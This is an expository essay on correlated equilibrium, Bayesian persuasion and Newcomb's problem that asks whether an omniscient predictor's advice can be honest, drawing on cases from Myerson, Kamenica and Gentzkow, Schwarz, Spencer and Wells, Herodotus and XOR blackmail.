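Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, gives the obedience condition in general form. Let *μ*(*d*, *o*) be the probability that the mediator recommends *d* to a player and *o* to everyone else, and let *u* be that player's payoff. For every *d* it might recommend and every alternative *e*,

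Σ *μ*(*d*, *o*) × *u*(*d*, *o*) ≥ Σ *μ*(*d*, *o*) × *u*(*e*, *o*),

where both sums run over all the possible *o*. If *d* is "swerve", the left side for Ann is ⅓ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 8/3 and the right side is ⅓ × 7 + ⅓ × 0 = 7/3.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains that a mediator who only gives recommendations can achieve any equilibrium outcome that people could reach through hints, messages or any other communication. The mediator could work out what each person would do in the original equilibrium and privately recommend exactly that. Anyone who gained by disobeying would also have gained by acting differently in the original equilibrium, which is impossible. Myerson calls this the revelation principle.

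### Why the mediator has to keep a secret

The mediator in Chicken can't tell the drivers everything. Suppose it picks the outcome where both swerve and tells them both. Ann then knows that Ben will swerve, so she would rather drive straight and get 7. Ben has the same reason to drive straight, so the plan fails.

If the mediator always announced both recommendations, the drivers would follow them only when the recommendations formed a Nash equilibrium. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria gives the drivers an average payoff above 14/3, so always announcing both would lower their average payoff by at least a third of a point.

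The mediator can't simply recommend the best joint outcome every time, either. Suppose it tells both drivers to swerve with probability *s*, and splits the rest equally between the two lopsided outcomes. A driver whom it tells to swerve will obey only if

6*s* + 2 × (1 − *s*)/2 ≥ 7*s*,

which means that *s* can be at most ½. At that limit each driver averages 5.25. If *s* were any higher, "swerve" would make Ann too confident that Ben was swerving as well.

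Secrecy can also keep people honest with the mediator. In Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at $0 or $80, a buyer values it at $20 or $100, and each value is equally likely. Each privately reports a value to the mediator. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100, they trade at $50. If the seller reports $80 and the buyer reports $100, they trade at $80 with probability 5/6. A seller who values the object at $0 gains $33.33 on average whether he reports $0 or $80, so he has no reason to lie. But if he learned that the buyer had reported $100, he would gain $50 by telling the truth and an average of $66.67 by lying.

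The Chicken mediator is arguably honest. It says nothing false, both drivers know it is withholding something, and both are better off because it does. But a third of the time it tells Ann to swerve when it knows Ben will swerve too, and that she would get 7 by ignoring it. If she finds out afterwards, she may feel that her adviser let her down.

The mediator could answer that Ann knew the rule, and that the same secrecy earned her 7 when she was told to drive straight. This seems a fair answer, but it shows that the obedience condition concerns what is best for Ann given what *she* knows, and an omniscient adviser always knows more. The adviser might even know in advance which outcome it would pick. Ann would still have reason to obey, since her reasons depend only on her own uncertainty about what Ben has heard.

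### Convicting 60% when 30% are guilty

The mediator was trying to help both drivers. But an adviser with its own aims can also meet the obedience condition, and can influence people's choices a surprising amount without saying anything false.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both mistakes equally bad. She and the prosecutor know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, the judge knows what he has chosen, and the law requires him to report the result truthfully.

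If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can double that by running a worse investigation:

1. The result is always "convict" for a guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it is "convict" with some probability *x*, and otherwise "acquit".
2. Out of 100 defendants, "convict" therefore comes up for all 30 guilty ones and for 70*x* of the innocent ones.
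3. The judge is willing to convict if at least half of these defendants are guilty, so 70*x* can be at most 30. The highest possible *x* is 3/7.
4. At that value, "convict" comes up for 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the judge convicts all 60. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor wants when she is indifferent. If she didn't, he could use a slightly lower *x*.)
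5. "Acquit" comes up for the other 40, who are all innocent.

No other investigation could lead to more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 people are.

The judge knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. But she isn't making a mistake by convicting when the investigation returns "convict", because no other verdict would serve her better.

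But she gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. If she follows the results, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is also 70. Following the recommendation serves her only in the sense that it doesn't hurt her.

### Can "convict" be honest advice about an innocent man?

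An ordinary prosecutor may not know which defendants are guilty. He runs an imprecise test and reports the result. An omniscient predictor in his place would know who is guilty. To get the same 60 convictions, it would have to say "convict" about 30 people it knew to be innocent.

This is deception by Sobel's definition. He calls a message deceptive if the speaker could have sent another one that would have brought the hearer's beliefs closer to the truth. "Convict" leaves the judge thinking that an innocent man is 50% likely to be guilty, whereas "acquit" would have made her certain he was innocent. The message is also damaging in Sobel's sense, because it leads her to convict someone she would otherwise have acquitted. But it isn't a lie in his sense unless people accept "convict" as meaning that the defendant is guilty.

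One objection is that nobody can deceive a hearer who has already allowed for the trick. The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that copies its prey's mating signal, and whether the signal is still deceptive once the prey has adapted and treats it as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator. Some philosophers accept that it isn't, because their formal definition of deception implies this, although they agree that it seems deceptive.

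The judge also takes the prosecutor's aims into account, and over many cases her beliefs are accurate. When she hears "convict", she thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and half of these defendants are. But this doesn't help an innocent defendant, or a judge who wants to know whether this particular defendant is guilty. It would be odd to say that a predictor had been honest with her if it knew the answer and chose the word that would lead her to the wrong one.

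Sobel's test may be too broad, however. It would apparently also count the Chicken mediator as deceptive whenever it told both drivers to swerve, because telling Ann to drive straight would have left her certain, and right, that Ben was swerving. A better test is whether the hearers would prefer an adviser that told them everything. The drivers wouldn't, because they would lose the extra third of a point, but the judge would, because she would then be right about all 100 defendants instead of 70. Withholding information seems compatible with honesty when the people who aren't told would have agreed to it for their own sake, and much less so when it only serves the adviser.

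### A hearer who doesn't know the rule

Kamenica (2019) limits this theory of persuasion to decision makers who understand how the information they receive is generated. Real judges and contestants often don't. If the judge wrongly believed that "convict" comes up only for guilty defendants, the prosecutor could arrange for it to come up every time, and the judge would convict all 100 people, 70 of them innocent.

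This advice fails the game theorists' test if we ask what she would do if she knew the rule, because she would stop following it. Asking this extends the test to hearers who don't know the rule, but it gives a strange result for the original investigation. A judge there might think that everyone she convicts is guilty, when half of them are innocent. The advice still passes, because she would convict the same 60 people if someone explained the rule to her. So advice can pass the test while the hearer is misinformed about what she is doing, as long as she isn't choosing badly by her own standards.

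The hearers also need to agree about the rule. In one of Aumann's examples, whatever one player wins, the other loses. If both play as well as they can, the first wins 1 from the second. But each player has two riskier options. The first player wins 9 if they pick matching risky options, and the second wins 9 if they don't. Suppose a mediator recommends only risky options. The first player thinks the recommendations match two-thirds of the time, and the second thinks they match one-third of the time. Both will obey, and each expects to win ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 9 = 3 on average. They can't both be right, since their winnings have to add up to zero.

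A hearer who has her own information is harder to steer. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a regulator who wants a depositor to keep her money in a bank. The bank is equally likely to be sound or insolvent. If the depositor stays, she gains 0.9 when the bank is sound and loses 1 when it isn't. If she leaves, her payoff is 0 either way.

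A regulator who knows a bank's condition can get a depositor to stay every time the bank is sound and 90% of the time when it is insolvent. Suppose she also hears a rumour that is right 70% of the time, and the regulator knows what she heard and adjusts its advice to fit, which Bergemann and Morris call "omniscient persuasion". Even then, it can keep her in an insolvent bank only 57% of the time. If the rumour were always right, the regulator couldn't keep her there at all. So the more people already know, the less an omniscient adviser can steer them against their interests.

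### An adviser that can change its rule

The prosecutor also has to stick to his rule after he sees the result. If nothing binds him and the judge has only his word for what the investigation found, he will say "convict" every time, because he always wants a conviction. The judge expects this, learns nothing from it and acquits everyone, so he gets none of the 60 convictions he would get if he were bound by the rule.

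Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser can do no better with any other way of communicating than with a binding rule, so the prosecutor can't get more than 60%. They argue that such rules are often realistic. For example, the US Supreme Court has ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals will consider a trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

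Even a well-meaning mediator needs a binding rule. Suppose the mediator in Chicken wants the two drivers, Ann and Ben, to have the highest possible total payoff, and can change its mind after it picks an outcome. They get 12 between them if both swerve and only 9 if just one does, so the mediator will always want to tell both to swerve. Ann and Ben can work this out, which gives each a reason to drive straight. The mediator can help them only if something holds it to the outcome it first picked.

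*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an adviser whose rule binds only some of the time. In its example, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes a message chosen by a political leader, and a firm reading it can't tell which it is. Suppose the prosecutor likewise follows his announced rule with probability *b*, and otherwise says "convict" whatever he has found. Even if the announced rule is perfectly accurate, he will say "convict" for about 70 × (1 − *b*) innocent people in every 100 defendants. The judge will go along with this only if that number is at most 30, so *b* must be at least 4/7. Above that level the prosecutor can still get his 60 convictions by announcing a more accurate rule to make up for the times he ignores it, but below it he gets none.

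The judge may also be able to check the prosecutor's totals but not individual cases. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the adviser can secretly change its rule as long as it sends each message as often as before. Checking the totals would be enough to keep the prosecutor to his plan. If he has to say "convict" 60 times and "acquit" 40 times, he gains nothing by changing which defendants get which message, because every conviction is worth the same to him. But a corrupt prosecutor who wanted to protect the guilty could say "convict" about 60 innocent people without changing the totals.

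An adviser with evidence to show may not need to bind itself to a rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the adviser privately runs several tests and discloses only the most favourable result, or stays silent if no result is worth showing. The hearer allows for this, and under some conditions the outcome is the same as with a binding rule. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that this always works in the settings economists have mostly studied, where the adviser's payoff rises with the hearer's belief, provided the best plan leads the hearer only to "credible" beliefs. These include complete certainty and any belief that gives the adviser everything it wants. The prosecutor's plan qualifies because the judge is certain that the people she acquits are innocent, and a conviction is all the prosecutor wants.

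These arrangements work only if the adviser has test results that it can hide but can't forge. A predictor that only says "take B" has no test results to show, so something else must make it follow its rule.

Omniscience makes this harder. In Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design* (2019), the adviser commits to its rule before anyone knows the facts. A predictor that has always known everything could not commit in advance like this, so it would have to keep to the rule while knowing, in every case, exactly what it could gain by breaking it. It would need at least as much discipline as a school that Kamenica and Gentzkow mention, which knows how well each student did but sticks to a policy of giving only coarse grades.

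If nothing binds the predictor and nobody rewards it for honesty, a contestant who hears "take B" has to infer from what the predictor wants how it decides what to recommend. If it wants her to win, she should take B. If it wants her to take B whatever the boxes hold, it would have said "take B" regardless, so she should choose as if it had said nothing.

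## Whether "take only one box" can be honest advice

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, everyone who follows the advice "take only the closed box" gets $1,000,000, and everyone who ignores it gets $1,000. But those who follow it leave $1,000 in the open box. Philosophers who favour taking both boxes think this is a mistake, and that an all-knowing adviser who recommended taking only one would not be giving honest advice.

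The game theorists' obedience condition supports two-boxers. If we hold the contents of the closed box fixed, the contestant would always get $1,000 more by disobeying, so the advice fails the condition. But one-boxers object to holding the contents fixed, so this argument won't persuade them.

### The friend who can see inside

Suppose a friend has looked inside the closed box and wants you to be as rich as possible. Whether she saw a million dollars or nothing, she would tell you to take both boxes, because you would get $1,000 more than by taking only the closed one. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, points out that you don't need a real friend, since you already know what she would say. You should do what a better-informed friend would advise, so you should take both boxes.

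Schwarz calls the principle behind this argument General Preference Reflection. For any question *Q*, if you prefer A to B whichever answer you suppose is true, you should prefer A to B even though you don't know the answer. Here *Q* is "What is in the closed box?", A is taking both boxes, and B is taking only one.

He supports the principle with a case in which you can change your mind. You register your choice, learn the answer to *Q*, and may then switch for a small fee. Someone who violates the principle would most like to take one box and not switch. But she can't carry out this plan, because once she knows what is in the box, she will pay to switch.

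Special Preference Reflection is the version in which *Q* covers all the relevant facts. Under this principle, if you know that A is objectively better than B, meaning better in light of everything that is true, you should prefer A. This applies directly to an omniscient predictor giving advice, because the predictor knows all the facts, and in light of them both boxes are better than one by $1,000. On this view, the predictor knows that "one box will leave you better off than two" is false.

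Evidential decision theory violates General Preference Reflection in Newcomb's problem. The theory's supporters can reply that the principle is false if "prefer" means "would rather learn". Schwarz agrees, and mentions counterexamples based on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the whole population. But he thinks they show only that the most welcome news and the best choice can differ.

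A one-boxer could also deny that any option is objectively better than another. Arif Ahmed and Jack Spencer (2020) argue in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* that evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values. Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, rejects objective values, while Spencer rejects evidential decision theory. If Ahmed is right, there is no fact about which choice is objectively best for the contestant, so even an omniscient being would not know of one.

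### When you can't guess what the friend would say

Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also recommend taking both boxes, but they think the usual argument for it is faulty. That argument relies on a rule against choosing an option if another would pay more in every situation you might be in, as long as your choice doesn't affect which situation you are in.

Spencer and Wells's counterexample has a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. You get whatever is in the box whose button you press. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button it expects you not to press and left the other empty. It is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. Right-handed presses also earn a $5 bonus, so whichever button you press, you would do better to press it with your right hand. But people who press with their right hand average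 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while those who use their left average 0.5 × $100 = $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand.

A friend who could see into these boxes would tell you to press a particular button with your right hand, never your left. But you don't know which button she would name, and as soon as you settle on one, you have reason to think the money is behind the other.

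Spencer and Wells therefore replace the faulty rule with a weaker one. Under the new rule, you must choose the option that would in fact turn out best if you are in a position to know which option that is and would still be in a position to know it after deciding on that option. In Newcomb's problem, you know that taking both boxes would turn out best, and you would still know it after deciding to take both, so you must take both. They call this the Objective Argument for two-boxing.

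Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that one-boxers could measure an option's objective value by what the chooser would expect from it if she knew every fact that her choice gives her no evidence about, rather than by what it would in fact bring. Her choice is evidence about the contents of the closed box, so this measure doesn't assume she knows them, and taking one box would still be better. Spencer and Wells reply with a case they call the Frustrater. The chooser can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40, and a predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expects her not to take. (If it expects her to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box.) If box A in fact holds the $100, A is surely the best option in light of all the facts, but by Ahmed's measure the envelope is best. An omniscient adviser who used his measure would have to ignore what it knew about the boxes.

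Even so, Spencer and Wells think that a chooser who doesn't know where the $100 is should take the envelope. This may be hard to combine with two-boxing. Borchert and Spencer's later paper, *Newcomb, Frustrated*, blends the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem to show how difficult it is to defend both verdicts.

### The people who follow the advice are rich

One-boxers can point out that they end up much richer than two-boxers. If every patient who followed a doctor's advice recovered and every patient who ignored it died, we would normally consider the advice sound.

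Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, go further and deny that the one-boxer would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. They argue that her psychological make-up leads to both her choice and the prediction. If she had been going to take both boxes, she would have been different when the predictor studied her, and the closed box would have been empty. They compare this to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through can't affect the shot, because the ball has already left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop on impact will hit the ball badly, because the follow-through is not independent of the rest of the swing.

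A backtracking counterfactual is a claim that the past would have been different if the present were different. David Lewis thought that we normally keep the past as it was instead and imagine a tiny miracle just before the choice, which leaves the million in the box. Viger and colleagues reply that the miracle would make the prediction wrong, contrary to the predictor's record. But their predictor is right only 99% of the time, so a causal theorist can accept one imaginary error. Their reply is stronger if the predictor can't err, because then nobody could leave with $1,001,000.

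Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, also thinks that one-boxers concede too much when they grant that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more. He proposes that what we cause depends on what our choices are evidence for, from our own point of view as we deliberate. If the contestant's choice is evidence about what is in the closed box, then on this proposal the contents causally depend on her choice, and causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box. The predictor could then truthfully say "you would be poorer if you took both."

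### Blue eyes and equal opportunity

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that one-boxers are richer but denies that this is because they choose well. He imagines a game called Bluecomb, which has the same two boxes, but the predictor is replaced by an observer who puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if he judges that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, and Green, who has green eyes, play every month. Blue always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000, while Green always takes both and usually gets $1,000. But Blue loses $1,000 a month by leaving the other box, and Green could not have done better.

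Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same. Suppose the predictor scans each contestant's brain for a property *E*, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with *E* usually face a full box, and people without it an empty one. The two groups don't have equal opportunities, so comparing their winnings doesn't show who chose better.

He says such comparisons are fair when everyone has the same opportunities. For example, a fair coin decides each month whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can buy the box for $3,000 or take it free. Dudley always buys it and loses $2,000 a month on average, while Watson takes it free and gains $1,000. Both have the same options, so Dudley is poorer because he chooses badly.

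A one-boxer could object that eye colour has nothing to do with how someone makes decisions, while *E* presumably does. This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously refute Wells, because by the time the contestant chooses, she can no more change what the scan found than Green can change his eyes. But Wells's argument is weaker as a criticism of the predictor's advice. If hearing the advice makes someone a one-boxer, and the predictor foresaw this, the advice is part of the reason she had the opportunity.

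### Paying the friend to keep quiet

Evidential decision theory gives one-boxers a strange reason to avoid the friend who can see inside the closed box. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem called Viewcomb, in which the player can look in the closed box before choosing or pay a fee not to. A follower of evidential decision theory knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the predictor will probably have left the closed box empty. If the predictor is 90% reliable, she expects $900,000 from taking one box without looking and $101,000 from looking and taking both, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Looking and still taking only one box seems insane, and evidential decision theory doesn't permit it, but it would make her richer on average.

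Elga (2020) turns this into a short play, *Newcomb University*. Professor Evidentia is about to give a visitor, Ms. Neutra, a painful electric shock for her own good. A week earlier, a very reliable machine predicted whether Evidentia would do this. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it arranged for Neutra to get twenty equally painful shocks that week. Neutra remembers whether she got them. Both want Neutra to get as few shocks as possible, and Neutra begs Evidentia not to go ahead. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears and sings. If she listened, she would decide that the shock was pointless whatever Neutra said, and would withhold it, and the machine would have predicted that.

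The play makes two-boxers look little better. Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets that predict whether he will touch them. If an outlet predicts that he will, it shocks him when he does and would give him a slightly worse shock if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it never shocks him, and would play a nice tune if he touched it. Touching an outlet is better whatever the prediction, so Causey touches them all and gets a shock every time, while students who haven't taken his course walk past unharmed.

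Elga thinks the professors face the same problem, apart from details that shouldn't matter, so we can't call both of them irrational. Our intuitions about at least one scene must be mistaken. He suggests that we may not fully believe what the professors say about their equipment. We can easily suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary and that Evidentia's machine is a smoke detector.

Wells thinks avoiding information can cost a one-boxer money even when the opportunities are equal. He adds a predictor and a light to the coin game. The coin determines what is in the box, and then the predictor predicts whether you will buy it.

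| | Predictor expects you to take it free | Predictor expects you to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the $6,000 cheque | Light on | Light on or off at random |
| Box contains the $4,000 bill | Light on or off at random | Light off |

You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to. Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential theorist sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, it must contain the cheque, so she expects to gain $3,000. If she takes it free, there is a one-third chance that it contains the bill, so she expects to gain only about $2,667. If she sees that the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by buying the box and $4,000 by taking it free. She would therefore buy it either way, although before looking she expects buying to lose her $2,000. To keep herself from buying, she pays the $2,000 not to look and takes the box free, losing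 $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box free whether the light is on or off, and gains $1,000 on average.

This time a fair coin filled all the boxes, so the evidential theorist can't complain that anyone arranged for her rival to face better ones. The case is a good argument against evidential decision theory as a general guide, but a weaker argument that taking one box is wrong in the original problem, because someone could take one box there and still refuse to pay to avoid the light.

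### The suit of armour

Ahmed argues that an informed friend can give bad advice. His example, as Schwarz adapts it, resembles Gallow's pauper case. You can spend your money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink. You care far more about surviving than about drinking, so you should obviously buy the armour. But suppose a time-traveller will first tell you whether you survive.

- If she says you will die, armour is a waste of money, and you may as well drink.
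- If she says you will live, armour is also a waste of money, since you are going to survive, and again you may as well drink.

By this reasoning, you would prefer the drink after hearing either answer, but you should buy the armour if you have heard neither. General Preference Reflection would then be false, and you could sometimes be right not to do what you know a better-informed adviser would recommend.

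Schwarz suspects that Ahmed's reasoning will convince only people who already favour taking one box, in which case the example adds nothing to Newcomb's problem. He also thinks the reasoning goes wrong after both answers.

Suppose the time-traveller says you will die, and you decide on the drink. You can then be confident that you will die without armour, most likely from a blow that armour would have stopped, so you should regard your decision as a mistake. But if you decide to buy the armour, you can be confident that you will die wearing it. Without it you would probably have died anyway, but you would have had the drink and some chance of surviving. Whichever option you settle on, the other looks better, so you have no settled preference for the drink. Decision theorists call such a problem unstable.

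Now suppose she says you will live. Like Gallow's pauper, you can then be happy with whichever option you settle on, as long as you don't mind being injured. There is also a third balance point, where you are fairly confident that you won't buy the armour and the two options look equally good. Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do when there are several such points. Schwarz would choose the best one, which is the drink. But a theory that follows how your confidence would shift as you deliberated might lead you to the armour, because hearing that you will survive is a sign that you will be wearing it.

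Since you don't clearly prefer the drink after both answers, the example doesn't refute the principle. Schwarz admits he has no proof that causal decision theory always satisfies it. He vaguely remembers working one out, but can't find it.

His rebuttal seems successful, and there may be a simpler one. Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who will smash your windshield unless you pay him $10. Whether or not the windshield ends up broken, you would rather still have the $10, but it would be absurd not to pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact. Armour can likewise affect whether you survive. A one-boxer can't claim that her choice affects the friend's report on the closed box unless, like Price, she thinks that it affects what is in the box.

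Ahmed also has an argument about two-step plans, which Weirich (2015) describes in a review that shares the title of Ahmed's book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In this version, the open box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. After choosing, but before opening the closed box, you bet on whether the predictor was right. You win $25 or lose $75 if you bet that it was right, and win $75 or lose $25 if you bet that it was wrong.

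| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the predictor was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that the predictor was right | $25 | $25 |

A causal theorist may follow the second plan. But a friend who had looked in the closed box would tell her that the first plan pays $50 more, whatever was in it. Weirich answers that you directly control only the choice in front of you, so you should judge each choice separately and not the whole sequence. This is reasonable, but it means that two-boxers, too, sometimes have to disregard a better-informed friend.

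### When the advice arrives

The friend in these arguments only reports what is in the box, but a predictor that also fills the box can give advice that is part of the reason the money is there. Suppose a contestant would take both boxes if nobody advised her, but will take only the closed box if the predictor tells her to. Her payoff depends on when she hears the advice and on whether the predictor foresaw the advice when it filled the boxes.

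| When she hears "take only the closed box" | Closed box | What she gets by following it | What she would have got if nobody had planned to advise her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor fills the boxes | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Afterwards, but the predictor foresaw it | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Afterwards, and whoever filled the boxes did not foresee it | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |

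If the predictor speaks before it fills the boxes, its advice changes what the contestant is going to do, and this causes the predictor to fill the closed box. Weirich notes that causal theorists generally accept that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem may rationally make herself a one-boxer beforehand, if she can. So even by their standards, the predictor can honestly advise her to become someone who will take only the closed box. They will still say that when she stands in front of the boxes, taking only one costs her $1,000.

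If the predictor speaks after filling the boxes, its advice can't cause the million to be there, but its earlier plan to give that advice can. The predictor knew that it would advise the chooser and that she would follow the advice, so it filled the closed box. If it had planned to say nothing, it would have foreseen that she would take both boxes and left the closed one empty. She therefore has good reason to be glad that it planned to advise her, but whether she has good reason to follow the advice is still in dispute, because the closed box is already full and disobeying would bring her another $1,000.

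The predictor now has a Newcomb problem of its own. Once the box is full, it could help her more by staying silent, since she would then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. But if it were going to stay silent, it would have foreseen this and left the box empty. Like the well-meaning mediator in Chicken, it can help her only if it keeps to its plan after it has a reason to abandon the plan.

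An omniscient predictor would foresee its own advice, so in the last row someone else must have filled the boxes. That person expected the contestant to take both and left the closed box empty. If she now follows the advice to take only one, she gets nothing. An evidential theorist can agree that this is bad advice. The contestant would follow it whatever she would otherwise have done, so her taking one box is no longer a sign that the closed box is full. Viger and colleagues make a similar concession. They say that if a contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom nobody has made a prediction about replaces her, the friend should take both boxes and hope that the contestant was a committed one-boxer.

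Timing matters just as much for the friend who can see inside. If nobody foresaw her visit, her advice to take both boxes earns a one-boxer an extra $1,000. But if the predictor foresaw that she would give this advice and that the one-boxer would follow it, it left the closed box empty. Her advice is still correct about the boxes in front of them, but the one-boxer would have been $999,000 richer if the friend had never planned to come.

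### Which sentences are true?

The predictor could say several things to encourage the contestant to take only the closed box. Their truth may depend on whether we read them causally, holding the contents of the boxes fixed, or evidentially, by what she would expect to get given each choice. The table assumes that the predictor never errs and that the contestant can't see into the closed box.

| What the predictor says | Causal reading, box full | Causal reading, box empty | Evidential reading |
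|---|---|---|---|
| "If you take only the closed box, you will get $1,000,000." | True | False: she would get nothing | True |
| "If you take both boxes, you will get $1,000." | False: she would get $1,001,000 | True | True |
| "One box will leave you better off than two." | False by $1,000 | False by $1,000 | True by $999,000 |
| "You should take only the closed box." | False | False | True |
| "People who take only the closed box leave richer than people who take both." | True | True | True |
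| "The two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone." | True | True | True |
| "I fill the closed box only if I foresee that you will take it alone." | True | True | True |

Lewis described the disagreement in much the same way, in a passage that Price quotes. Sentences with "will" convince one-boxers: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I won't. Sentences with "would" convince two-boxers: if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand dollars. Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, thought the "would" sentences could be correct once the choice was over. But he thought a person who had not yet chosen would be a fool to ignore how likely she was to get only $1,000 by taking both.

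An adviser who hadn't seen inside the box could sincerely rely on the evidential reading, but this is harder for an omniscient one. In Elga's play, Evidentia says that Neutra will almost certainly end up with one shock if she gives it and twenty if she doesn't. Neutra, who knows what happened last week, replies that these two statements "are not both true". The predictor is in Neutra's position because it knows what is in the closed box. If the box is full, the contestant can reasonably believe "if you take both boxes, you will get $1,000", but only because she doesn't know what the predictor knows.

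In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, Schwarz gives a more general reason to doubt that the predictor can use the evidential reading. He argues that "what will happen if she does this?" depends on what information we have, while "what would happen if she did this?" makes sense even when we take every fact into account, including which option she is going to take. A predictor that spoke from everything it knew would then be able to compare the options only by what each *would* bring about, and on that comparison taking two boxes is better than taking one.

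The predictor could make clear that it is speaking from the contestant's point of view by saying, "Given what you know, you should expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both." A causal theorist can accept this as true and still take both boxes. But the statement would stop being true if the predictor then told the contestant what is in the closed box.

The instruction "take only the closed box" makes no claim about what she would get from either choice. The predictor can say it sincerely if it wants her to be a millionaire, and it was able to fill the box because it planned to give this advice. If she asks why she should obey, it can truthfully explain its rule for filling the box and tell her how other contestants have done. But if it adds that she would be worse off taking both boxes, that is true only if Price or Viger and colleagues are right about what would have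 happened. On the ordinary reading, the million stays in the box whichever choice she makes, so the predictor would be lying.

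## What honesty requires beyond true words

In A. D. Godley's translation of Herodotus's *Histories* (1920), King Croesus of Lydia asks two oracles whether he should attack Persia. Both answer that he will destroy a great empire if he sends an army against the Persians, and advise him to find and befriend the mightiest of the Greeks. Croesus is very pleased and attacks, but he loses and destroys his own empire.

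Croesus later complains to Delphi, one of the oracles he consulted. The priestess replies that he "is wrong to complain", because Apollo told him only that a great empire would fall, and he should have asked whose.

The oracle's statement was true, and its "if" condition was met, since Croesus attacked and an empire fell. By Stokke's test, it was also misleading without being a lie. The priestess could have added "though it may be yours" without contradicting herself, so she suggested that Persia would fall but didn't say it. The advice about allies strengthened that suggestion, because a king about to ruin himself would have little need for them.

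"You should have asked" is a reasonable defence for a human adviser who didn't foresee the misunderstanding, but a much weaker one for a god who knew that Croesus would misunderstand the answer and wouldn't ask. Apollo could say that he foresaw the mistake but didn't want it, and the traditional definition of deception requires intent. According to Herodotus, Apollo claimed to be on Croesus's side, saying that he couldn't change fate but had delayed the fall of the Lydian capital by three years and saved Croesus from burning.

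Even so, "if you attack, you will destroy your own empire" would have been just as true, and Croesus would presumably have stayed at home. Sobel's definition of deception doesn't require intention, so under it the oracle's answer was deceptive simply because a clearer one was available. And if a speaker knows exactly how the hearer will understand each sentence and picks the misleading one, it is hard to believe the speaker didn't mean to mislead. An omniscient predictor is therefore responsible for what people understand it to mean, as well as for what it says.

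### The termite letter

Croesus lost his empire because he believed something false. A truthful predictor can also take advantage of someone who has misunderstood nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. It also predicts whether she would pay it $1,000 if it sent her a certain letter. In the letter, it explains that it has written to her if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

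- She has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

The predictor keeps to this rule and is never wrong, so any letter it sends is true.

| | She would pay if she got the letter | She would refuse if she got the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

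Suppose the letter arrives, and the homeowner follows evidential decision theory. She reasons as follows:

1. The predictor is honest and never wrong, so exactly one of the two statements is true.
2. If I pay, the second statement is false. The first must then be true, so I have no termites and lose only $1,000.
3. If I refuse, the first statement is false. The second must then be true, so I have termites and lose $1,000,000.
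4. I would much rather learn that I am losing $1,000, so I should pay.

The first three steps are correct. But the house either had termites or didn't before the predictor wrote to her, and paying can't change that. Her willingness to pay affects whether she gets a letter. Suppose there are 1,000 homeowners, and the same 100 have termites whether or not they would pay. If they would all pay, the predictor writes to the 900 without termites and collects $900,000. If they would all refuse, it writes to the 100 with termites and collects nothing.

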